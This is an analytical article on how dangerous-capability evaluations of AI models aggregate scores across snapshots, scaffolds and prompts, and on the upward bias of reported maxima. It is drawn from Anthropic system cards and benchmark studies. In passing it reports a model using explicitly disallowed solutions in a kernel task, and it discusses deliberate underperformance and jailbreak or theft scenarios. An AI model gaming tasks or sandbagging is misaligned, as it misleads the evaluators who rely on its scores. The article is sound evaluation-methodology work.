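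## Claude Opus 4.6: reporting whichever version of the model scored highest

Bank regulators specify when a bank must average and when it must take the maximum, but AI developers largely make those choices themselves. They explain them in system cards, which cover a new model's abilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, contains a clear example of taking the maximum.

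The elicitation scenarios here include different versions of the model. Anthropic saved snapshots during training and tested several with safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic took what it called a conservative approach and included "all scores achieved by any model snapshot" in its assessment. Many of the dangerous-capability results in the card therefore come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

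### Maxima and averages in one document

Anthropic ran several snapshots of the model on each automated biology test and reported the highest score. For the autonomy tests, the model made 30 attempts at each task, and Anthropic mostly reported the best one. Other results in the same system card are averages.

| Test | What Anthropic reported | Result | Mark for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Highest of five | 0.79 and 0.90 | 0.80 |
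| Virology questions with images | Mean | 0.483 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Time-series forecasting, medium variant | Lowest error in any trial | 5.76 | 5.8 (lower is better) |
| 45 hard software-repair tasks | Mean over ten trials | 21.24 solved | 22.5 |
| Experts writing a virology protocol with the model's help | Mean over participants | 6.6 critical failures | 1.8 (lower is more dangerous) |
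| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | Solved at least once in 30 attempts | about 100% | none |
| CyberGym, a test on software vulnerabilities | Solved in a single attempt | 66% | none |

The figure for the image questions is the mean score of the highest-scoring snapshot, so it combines averaging with taking the maximum. This is the Max-ES rule from the bank comparison with a tail share of 100%.

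The software-repair result is so close to its threshold of 22.5 that the choice of rule could have changed the outcome, since the best of the ten trials might well have passed it. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model reliably completes most of the tasks, and an average measures reliability better than a maximum. In the forecasting test, one trial beat the threshold of 5.8, but an average over the trials would almost certainly have missed it.

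The two hacking results count attempts differently. Pass@30 counts an exercise as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, so it is a maximum over attempts and rises as the evaluator allows more of them. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 100% and 66% which benchmark is harder. Pass@30 is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but if the first failure alerts the defenders, pass@1 is closer to what the attacker can expect.

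This mixture follows partly from the purpose of each test. Anthropic uses most of its dangerous-capability tests to rule a capability out, concluding that the model lacks it if the score falls below a threshold. Reporting the highest score makes that conclusion harder to reach by mistake. Anthropic uses other tests to rule a capability in, and these require consistent performance, which is a reason to average. A model that crosses a rule-out threshold does not necessarily have the dangerous capability, but the test can no longer be used to show that it doesn't.

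For ordinary benchmarks, Anthropic generally averages over five trials at the highest effort setting, but more effort does not always raise the score. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at the "max" setting and 62.7% at the "high" setting just below it. Anthropic put the lower figure in its main table. An evaluator who wants the maximum score therefore needs to run both settings.

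### The experimental scaffold

The largest difference between scenarios came from a task in which the model had to speed up kernels, the low-level routines that do much of the computing in AI systems. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speedup represents about one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold, equivalent to just under eight hours of expert work, and 427-fold with an experimental one, equivalent to more than 40 hours. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting performance more than the model's own abilities were.

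The average of the two results is about 309, which is above the 300-fold mark. If an evaluator averages the logarithms of the speedups instead, so that every doubling counts equally, the figure is about 285, which is below the mark, but the maximum is still 427.

For its official verdict on whether Opus 4.6 had reached the next autonomy threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff rather than on the maximum score. A model reaches that threshold if it can do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so they could no longer rule this capability out. Anthropic asked the staff whether the model could replace such a researcher after three more months of work on elicitation and scaffolding. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

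Anthropic then contacted all five who had given the more alarming answers. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the final count was 0 of 16. Anthropic had reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with these. But rechecking just the high answers could only lower the count. With the snapshots, by contrast, Anthropic had used the highest result to represent the whole set.

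### Why an attacker's choice favours the maximum

A capability evaluator, unlike a bank facing the market, must account for an opponent who chooses the conditions. If an attacker can try every tested scenario and recognise the one that works best, the relevant success rate is the highest one. Averaging in the scenarios that failed would understate the danger, because they don't affect what the attacker achieves.

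The same reasoning applies where there is no attacker. If the concern is that a model could automate AI research, the developer's own researchers choose the scaffold, and they also want the one that works.

A further advantage of the maximum is that refusals or weak effort in a scenario do not lower it unless that scenario had the top score. In the earlier example, five equally weighted scenarios scored 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80. If refusals lower the 0.50 score to 0.20, the maximum stays at 0.80, while the tail average at a 40% share falls from 0.65 to 0.625. If refusals instead lower the top score from 0.80 to 0.10, the maximum falls to 0.50 and the tail average to 0.475. The maximum therefore protects against poor elicitation only if the evaluator has elicited the model well in at least one strong scenario. It does not protect against a model that deliberately underperforms in every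 scenario.

Anthropic relied on this property when its automated review of the autonomy tests found grading failures, submission format problems and other faults that could have affected scores. It judged that these faults did not change the overall picture, partly because it had made 30 attempts per test and mostly reported the maximum.

This argument works for faults that lower a score, but the same review found one that could raise it. In two parts of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the task explicitly disallowed. One invalid run among 30 has one-thirtieth of the weight in a mean, but it can determine the result if the evaluator reports the maximum. A lucky run can also inflate the maximum, though by less. Evaluators who report a maximum should therefore read the transcript of the top run before publishing its score.

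The argument also assumes that the attacker can recognise a good result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes expert testers who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's (3 on a scale from 0 to 4), and a third gave it 0. Users who did not know how to challenge the model caught its errors less often and tended to carry them forward. The maximum therefore overstates the danger from a novice who cannot tell the best plan from the others.

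### Whose success each rule describes

Both rules reweight the scenarios, and the cap on the new weights shows what kind of attacker each one fits. In the notation used earlier,

tail average = the highest possible value of q₁a₁ + … + qₙaₙ

where the new weights q₁, …, qₙ add up to 1 and each qᵢ is between 0 and wᵢ/s. The tail average is thus the worst expected score when no scenario may receive more than 1/s times its original weight. Without that cap, it becomes the maximum.

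If wᵢ is the share of attackers who would use scenario i, then in any group containing a share s of all attackers, at most wᵢ/s of its members can use that scenario. The tail average is therefore the mean success rate of the share s of attackers who use the strongest scenarios, which is a tenth of all attackers when s is 10%. The maximum is the success rate of a single attacker who can use the best scenario, however rare it is.

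The kernel results show how much the cap matters. The following table uses Anthropic's speedups but invented starting weights of 5% for the experimental scaffold and 95% for the standard one.

| Tail share | New weight on the experimental scaffold | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 202-fold |
| 20% | 25% | 249-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 309-fold |
| 5% or less | 100% | 427-fold |

The tail average passes the 300-fold mark once the experimental scaffold has about 46% of the weight in it, which happens at any tail share below about 10.8%. If the scaffold's starting weight were 1% instead of 5%, the tail share would have to be below about 2.2%. Whether the result passes the mark therefore depends as much on a guess about how common the experimental scaffold is as on the model.

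The two biological thresholds in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card concern very different attackers. The lower threshold concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. There could be many such people, with unequal skills and tools, so a tail average would describe the best-equipped part of that population, but only if its composition were known. The higher threshold concerns state programmes with moderate resources. Such a programme can try scaffolds until it finds a good one, as the maximum assumes.

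Even for the larger population, the tail average has two weaknesses. First, a prompt or scaffold that one skilled person publishes can quickly spread to everyone else, so the share using the strongest scenario may grow after the evaluation. If everyone adopted it, the tail average would equal the maximum. Second, when one success could cause a catastrophe, whether anyone succeeds matters most, and the average over the most capable tenth of attackers can be low even if one of them has a method that works.

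The original weights are also hard to estimate. Developers see some real misuse. Anthropic, for example, mentions an extortion case and an espionage campaign that it attributes to a state-sponsored group. Such cases could help an evaluator estimate how common each method is, but they include only detected attackers. The data would omit people who use unusual methods to avoid detection, and those people may belong in the tail.

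The weights could instead stand for the probability that an attacker gains access to each scenario. Outsiders cannot get a helpful-only snapshot by asking for it, but they might steal one. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not think such states were currently prioritising this.

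In an invented example, the released model scores 0.10 with a plain prompt and 0.35 with the best known way around its safeguards, while a stolen version without safety training scores 0.60. If the probability of theft is 5%, the attacker's expected score is 0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.36. This calculation takes the highest score the attacker can get with and without the theft, then averages the two by probability. The Basel rule uses the reverse order. The maximum comes first here because the attacker chooses the prompt but not whether the theft succeeds. The expected score is useful for estimating risk, but if the threshold concerns what the model can do, the relevant figure is still 0.60.

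### A ceiling built from what someone tried

Anthropic reports the highest score to get "a better estimate of the capabilities ceiling". That wording is reasonable as long as readers remember that the score is an estimate. "Worst case" is too strong a name for the score because, leaving aside luck in the scoring, the maximum over the scenarios tested can't be higher than the maximum over all possible scenarios and may be much lower.

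On the kernel task, for example, the apparent ceiling would have been 190-fold with only the standard scaffold, just below the mark for eight hours of expert work. The experimental scaffold raised it by a factor of about 2.25. This is only one task, and a third scaffold might have raised the ceiling again.

Switching to the tail average would usually lower the estimate further. If testers may have missed a strong scenario, the remedies are to test more scenarios or leave a safety margin.

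A lower bound is enough to show that a model can complete a dangerous task, because the model only has to succeed under one valid scenario. Anthropic uses most of its tests to rule capabilities out, which is harder to do with a lower bound because a model that fails under every scenario tested might still succeed under an untested one.

Before ruling a capability out, an evaluator could allow for better elicitation. If the result is a speedup, they could multiply the highest score by a safety factor and check that the product is still below the threshold. A factor of 2.25 would have covered the gap between the two scaffolds, but anyone choosing the factor before the experimental scaffold existed would have had to guess. Anthropic made a similar allowance without a numerical factor when it asked staff in a survey about three further months of work on elicitation and scaffolding.

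Changes in the testing software can also move a result. Before the September card, Anthropic updated the program that runs its virology questions. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 under the old program to 0.55 under the new one, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The maximum over both programs is 0.59 for each model, which is consistent with that view but doesn't show that either score changed.

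### When no single model has all the scores

Taking the highest score in each area from several snapshots can produce a profile that no single snapshot has. Suppose snapshot A scores 0.70 on biology and 0.30 on hacking, while snapshot B scores 0.40 and 0.60 (again invented figures). The compiled profile is 0.70 and 0.60, although neither snapshot has both scores. The compiled scores add up to 1.30, while each real snapshot's scores add up to 1.00. The two scaffolds in the bank comparison showed the same mismatch.

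This objection matters little when each capability has its own threshold. Anthropic can decide whether biology needs stronger safeguards even if the snapshot that scored highest on biology is poor at hacking. But the composite is misleading if someone uses it to describe an attack that requires both skills, or to compare a new model's overall profile with an older one's.

A more serious concern is that an earlier snapshot may not represent the released model. If later training removed an ability, the earlier score overstates what users can do. A little fine-tuning might easily restore the ability, but that would need to be tested. In February, Anthropic had some evidence of how similar the versions were. Expert red-teaming and the trials with human participants took too long to repeat on every version, so the company ran them on one earlier helpful-only snapshot. It then used the automated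 tests to check that this snapshot's capabilities were comparable to the released model's.

The maximum can also underestimate the final model's capability. Suppose an earlier helpful-only snapshot answers every request and succeeds at 70% of the tasks. The final model is more capable and would succeed at 80% if it answered every request, but it refuses half of them and scores 40%. The maximum of the two scores is 70%, below the 80% that a helpful-only version of the final model would reach. Testing that version would give a better estimate than any way of combining the two scores.

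For the chemical and biological tests in the June card, Anthropic assigned each kind of test to one version of the model instead of reporting the highest score from several. The general procedure was still to evaluate several snapshots and base the decision on the release candidates and on trends during training. Red-teaming, the trials with participants and the automated tests on known biological weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. The automated tests on novel weapons used the final Mythos 5, because refusals were not a problem there. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but with weaker safeguards.

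This arrangement avoids choosing a version after seeing its score, which reduces the effect of luck. It also relies more on the assumption that the two versions have similar abilities. Anthropic expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar but did not compare them directly. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

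The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses much the same division but describes it inconsistently. Anthropic first writes that all the evaluations in that part ran on the final Mythos 5.1 snapshot, then that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered them. Readers need to know which version produced each score, especially when a result is close to its threshold, as on one of the long virology tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80.

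If an evaluator reports every snapshot's scores alongside the maximum, readers can see how far the released model was from the highest result. They can also check whether one unusual snapshot accounts for most of the high scores.

### Matching the attacker's means

A scenario should count only if the attacker in question could use it. We can learn little from the experimental scaffold about a novice with no access to it, or from a test limited to plain prompts about a state programme. The time allowed also matters. In Anthropic's virology protocol trials, the groups using Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6 critical failures on average, while those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had four days and made 5.6. Anthropic notes that the different conditions may explain some of the gap.

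The tail average addresses differences in attackers' resources by limiting how much weight a rare scenario can receive. A more direct method is to leave out the scenarios that a given attacker cannot use and take the maximum of the rest. If scenario i requires cᵢ in money, skill or time, and the attacker has B, the figure to report is the highest aᵢ among scenarios with cᵢ ≤ B. For a fixed B, this is a maximum over a fixed list, so it satisfies all five axioms. It also cannot fall as the attacker's resources grow, as the following invented scores show.

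| Attacker | Scenarios within reach | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Plain prompts to the released model | 0.15 |
| Skilled criminal group | The same, plus published scaffolds and known ways around safeguards | 0.35 |
| State programme | The same, plus its own scaffolds and a stolen helpful-only version | 0.60 |

An evaluator would still have to choose which scenarios belong in each row, but that choice is easier to examine than a claim that 5% of attackers have a certain scaffold. It also depends partly on how the developer controls access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two configurations of one underlying model, released in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Whether a skilled criminal group could reach the scenarios that lack Fable's safeguards depends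 on how well Anthropic checks those applications.

Each row also needs its own threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's assessment of biological risk from the November models. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but asks what higher number would have changed that decision. Anthropic reports that no team's plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This maximum is low, but without a stated threshold for the score, a reader cannot tell whether a 5 would have changed the decision.

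## Three agent scaffolds on one benchmark: how much of the maximum is noise

Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled the best speedup on one task, but one task isn't enough to show how much scaffolds usually matter or how much of a highest score is luck. The June 2026 experiment *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives better evidence on both. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. It measures general ability rather than danger, so it is useful here only for showing how the maximum and the tail average behave on real scaffold scores.

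Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each under each of three scaffolds. ReAct is a single loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model separate roles for planning, using tools and deciding whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without an error.

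The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Most of the errors came from one software fault. Starace calculated the gaps twice, once counting the affected runs as failures and once excluding them.

| Model | Level 1, errors as failures | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, errors as failures | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
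| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1 once the faulty runs were left out, but at Level 2 Opus, the strongest, had the largest gap of all.

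The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain because a software fault ended some of its runs. When a Claude model tried to fetch a web page, Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. At Level 2 this ended 96 Opus runs under the two structured scaffolds and none under ReAct. Counting those runs as failures penalises the better scaffolds. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which might not hold if questions that need a lot of web browsing are harder. Opus lost 46 planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2 to errors of all kinds. The gap is 14 points if all 46 would have failed and 32 if all would have succeeded.

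The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of structure and tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Level 2 scores differ by 1 point for Opus, 26 for Haiku and 11 for Gemini. The differences for Haiku and Gemini are too large to attribute to chance. Structure alone can therefore affect scores considerably, but the better structure was planner-actor-rater for Haiku and planner-then-executor for Gemini. An evaluator who used only one of these structures for both models would have underestimated one of them.

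### A different leader under each rule

We can calculate the maximum, the average of the top two scaffolds and the mean of all three from Starace's accuracies. Because the three scaffolds are weighted equally, the top-two average is a tail average with a share of two thirds. Each accuracy is already an average over runs, so taking the maximum is the Max-ES rule. These are the Level 2 results.

| Model | Maximum, completed runs | Top two, completed runs | Mean, completed runs | Maximum, errors as failures | Top two, errors as failures | Mean, errors as failures |
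|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **0.860** | 0.806 | 0.769 | **0.860** | **0.806** | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.849 | **0.837** | 0.745 | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.822 | 0.800 | **0.788** | 0.822 | 0.800 | **0.788** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.668 | 0.620 | 0.609 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.529 | 0.422 | 0.366 | 0.426 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

On completed runs, Gemini leads on the maximum because it has the best single scaffold, Opus leads on the top-two average because it has two good ones, and GPT-5.5 leads on the mean because it does about equally well under all three. If errors count as failures, Gemini leads on both the maximum and the top-two average, and GPT-5.5 still leads on the mean. At Level 1, GPT-5.5 leads under every rule, and the ranking changes only on the mean of completed runs, where Opus overtakes Gemini for second place.

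The leads at Level 2 are all less than 4 points, and the 95% interval for Gemini's best score runs from 79% to 92%. The ranking depends on luck as well as on the rule for combining scores, and another 86 questions might well have produced a different order.

Luck also accounts for part of the gaps between scaffolds. Starace reports an interval for each gap, and every interval had to exclude zero because the highest score minus the lowest is never negative. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, the interval for the gap is 2 to 13 points. A direct comparison of the same two scaffolds, which allows either to come out ahead, gives an interval from 13 points in favour of one to 2 points in favour of the other. Starace calls this case borderline. The direct comparison is the better guide, and it doesn't rule out that the two scaffolds are equally good.

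We can also estimate the gap that luck alone would produce. For any three scores, the highest minus the lowest is half the sum of the absolute pairwise differences, and Starace's pairwise intervals show how much each difference varies by chance. If the errors are roughly normal, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points for GPT-5.5 at either level, and the highest score would be about 2 points above the true rate on average. Starace found gaps of 4 and 6 points. For Opus at Level 2, luck would also produce a gap of about 4 points, but Starace found a gap of 28. Luck can't explain most of that gap, although the unequal tools might.

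### Two comparisons that found smaller differences

In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, asked whether specialised coding scaffolds would beat METR's general ones. Jurkovic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and measured their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Jurkovic compared the scaffolds by bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random samples of the data, drawn with repeats allowed. Claude Code beat the default scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat it in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

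Jurkovic checked whether the specialised scaffolds could score higher. When they fell far behind on a task, Jurkovic read the transcripts, found some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. However, METR's preliminary measurements suggest that each model's default was the better of METR's two general scaffolds for that model, which makes the default harder to beat. Claude Code and Codex are also mostly used with a person checking the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though there was no user.

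Vats and Golev (July 2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest difference between scaffolds for the same model is 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 18. (A separate breakdown of outcomes in the paper lists 17, 22 and 21 solved tasks for MiniMax, which would make the difference 10 points.) One scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, which matters for an attacker with a small budget even when the success rates are the same.

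The six security tasks in this set are the closest to a dangerous capability. With both models pooled, each scaffold had twelve runs on these tasks. One scaffold succeeded in one run (8%) and the other two succeeded in two runs each (17%), so the doubled rate comes from a single extra success.

These studies used different tasks and models, so they don't contradict Starace's. Scaffolds sometimes differ a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and the maximum behaves differently in each case.

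### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 0.50 under each of ten scenarios, and an evaluator tests it on a separate set of 50 tasks under each one. Each score is an unbiased estimate of that rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. But the evaluator reports the highest of the ten, which is usually too high by chance and averages about 0.61. The mean of the top three scores averages about 0.575, which is closer to the true rate but still too high.

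This model's maximum would reach a danger threshold of 0.60 about two times in three. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the bias and lowers the expected maximum to about 0.55. Adding scenarios increases the bias. With 100 scenarios of 50 tasks each, the expected maximum is about 0.68, while a tail average at the same 30% share rises only to about 0.58. If all the scenarios use the same tasks, a batch of easy tasks raises every score together, and less of the luck comes from choosing among scenarios.

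Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that if each score is unbiased, the highest score is on average at least as high as the true maximum, and strictly higher unless the truly best scenarios always score highest. No adjustment can remove this bias in every case, because no unbiased estimator of the true maximum exists for normal distributions and many others.

How large the bias is depends on how much the scenarios really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the amount by which the top-scoring candidate's measured score exceeds its own true value. If there is no error common to all the candidates, then

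overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected highest of that many standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for ten. In the example above, all the variation is noise, so h² is 0 and the overstatement is 0.07 × 1.54, or about 0.11. If real differences account for all the variation, the overstatement is zero.

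The next table extends the example to true rates that vary between scenarios around an average of 0.50. Noise stays at about 0.07, and both the true rates and the noise are normally distributed. Each figure is an average over many hypothetical evaluations.

| Standard deviation of the true rates | True maximum | Measured maximum | Measured top-three average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.575 |
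| 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.755 | 0.68 |

In the middle row the top-three average is right because the luck in the top three scores happens to offset the inclusion of two weaker scenarios. In the bottom row the average is 5 points too low, while the maximum is only about 2 points too high. So a tail average reduces the effect of luck but doesn't reliably correct for it. To choose the right tail share, an evaluator would need to know how much the scenarios really differ, and with that knowledge they could correct the maximum directly.

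### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

A common remedy is to split the tasks into two halves, choose the scenario that scores best on one half, and report its score on the other. The chosen scenario may have been lucky on the first half, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the split is needed even when evaluators are only comparing prompts and not training anything, because the bias comes from choosing and scoring on the same data.

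Splitting errs in the other direction and can underestimate the maximum. The scenario chosen from the first half is sometimes not the best one, and the second half then gives an accurate score for that weaker scenario. Van Hasselt proves that the result is on average below the true maximum whenever such a mistake is possible. This error is cautious when the goal is to show that a new algorithm beats an old one, but in a safety evaluation it can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

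Choosing a scaffold on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half can also produce a larger error than taking the higher full score. Suppose two scaffolds have true success rates of 0.60 and 0.50, and each runs on its own set of 50 tasks. The higher of the two full scores averages about 0.61, which is 1 point too high. With only 25 tasks to choose on, the evaluator picks the weaker scaffold about 24% of the time, so the score on the other half averages about 0.576, which is more than 2 points too low. Many dangerous-capability tests also have too few tasks to split. For example, Anthropic's virology results for Opus 4.6 included two long tasks.

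Repeated runs don't solve this problem. Starace's three attempts per question could be split, with two used to choose the scaffold and one to score it. That would remove the luck of individual runs but not the luck of which questions are in the test, because both parts would use the same questions.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the tasks ten times and average the results, so that no single split decides the outcome. Instead of choosing one winner, they also weight each candidate in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scores 0.10 higher gets only about 11% more weight. For Opus's three Level 2 scores on completed runs, this weighting gives an average of 0.761, much closer to the mean of 0.745 than to the maximum of 0.849.

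This makes the method unsuitable for a danger score in that form, and it complicates the experimental evidence. On maths and law questions, the best prompt's score on the data used to choose it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above Zhang and colleagues' reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of that difference is luck, and part comes from comparing a maximum with something close to a mean. Zhang and colleagues used soft weights because picking a single winner reduced the coverage of their confidence intervals to 89.8% when candidates were nearly tied. With soft weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

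### Resampling the whole selection

Another remedy is to keep all the tasks and estimate the bias. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, scores every scenario on it and picks the highest-scoring one. That scenario's score on the redrawn tasks will usually be higher than its score on the original tasks, and the average excess over many redraws estimates the bias.

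The ordinary bootstrap underestimates the bias when scenarios are nearly tied. Suppose two scaffolds are equally good but score 0.56 and 0.50 by chance. The redraws treat the first as really better, so it wins most of them and the scaffolds change places less often than they should. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, avoid this by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. The redrawn scores are then noisier, and the chance lead of 0.06 matters less. If the benchmark has N tasks and each redraw has m,

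estimated bias = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the redraw − its original score)

The square root scales the answer down to match the full number of tasks. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which would be 55 for Starace's 86 Level 2 questions.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 14 ordinary benchmarks and estimated that the bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest estimates, 3.07 and 3.86, came from the only two benchmarks with just 50 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and 173 entries, each a model together with its scaffold. Correcting for the bias there lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Three of the top seven entries use Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds, though not all at the same effort setting, and they score 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. Xu and colleagues put all three in a group of entries that they can't rank from the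 task results.

To check the method, they ranked entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It can lower the score too much when real differences are about as large as the noise, and for a danger score that would again be an error in the unsafe direction. It also estimates the true rate of the top-scoring scenario, which may be lower than that of the scenario that is truly best.

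### Reporting an upper limit

An evaluator worried about underestimation can report a figure that the true maximum is unlikely to exceed. One way is to calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for each scenario and report the highest. The limit for the scenario with the highest true score will be at or above that score 95% of the time. The reported limit is at least as high as that one, so it covers the true maximum at least 95% of the time, however many scenarios there are.

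To show that a capability is present, the evaluator needs a stricter limit. Any of the ten lower limits could be too high by chance, so the evaluator should divide the 5% error allowance by ten and use a 99.5% limit for each. If the highest of ten scores is 0.61 on 50 tasks, the upper limit is about 0.72 and the stricter lower limit is about 0.43. A threshold of 0.60 lies between them, so the evaluator can't tell from this test whether the model is above or below it. With 200 tasks and a highest score of 0.55, the limits would be about 0.61 and 0.46, still on either side of the threshold.

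The upper limit accounts for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for untested scenarios or for runs that scored well by breaking the rules.

### When luck matters to the decision

An upward bias does little harm when the purpose is to rule a capability out and the highest score is well below the threshold, because correcting the bias would only lower the score further. It also does little harm when the score is so far above the threshold that no plausible correction would bring it below. For scores in between, the bias sometimes leads to an unnecessary safeguard or delay, which a developer may reasonably accept to avoid missing a real danger.

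Relying on this bias as a safety margin would be a mistake. It is largest when the test is small and the scenarios are about equally good. It nearly disappears when one scenario is far better than the others, which is when the evaluator has most reason to fear that an untested scenario would be better still. A developer who wants a margin should choose one and state it.

The bias is a bigger problem when comparing models. If an evaluator tested last year's model under three scenarios and this year's under ten, with 50 tasks for each scenario, two models with the same true rate of 0.50 would have expected maxima of 0.56 and 0.61. The apparent gain would come entirely from the extra scenarios. A fair comparison requires testing both models under the same scenarios with the same number of tasks.

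Noise in the maximum can also make an ineffective safeguard look effective. Suppose a developer tests ten attacks, measures a success rate of 0.61 for the best one, adds a safeguard, and retests only that attack on new tasks. If all ten attacks have a true rate of 0.50 and the safeguard has no effect, the score will still fall to about 0.50. The developer should choose the attack on one set of tasks and then measure it, with and without the safeguard, on another.

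When the highest score is just over a threshold, the most useful next step is to run more tasks. Retesting the top few scenarios takes fewer runs than retesting all of them, but retesting only the winner would repeat the problem with splitting, since the best scenario may have come second or third. An attacker who can choose among scaffolds benefits from the best one's true rate, not from chance variation in its test score. The evaluator should therefore retest every scenario that could plausibly be the best and compare the highest of the new upper limits with the threshold.

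## Hundreds of rewordings of one instruction: how the list of scenarios moves each rule

Building a new scaffold takes work, but an evaluator can easily generate hundreds of prompts, and the choice of which ones to test can change the result. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) measured how much wording alone can matter. They tested 20 language models on 39 harmless language tasks, such as finding a rhyme. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instruction and then checked the rewordings by hand. This left an average of 240 rewordings per task in the LMentry benchmark and 175 per task in BIG-bench Hard. The study used up to 100 examples for each wording, for a total of about 6.5 million test instances.

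The models, now several generations old, were very sensitive to wording. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL by 46 points on average and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 28. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, the models ranked in mostly opposite orders under at least one pair of wordings.

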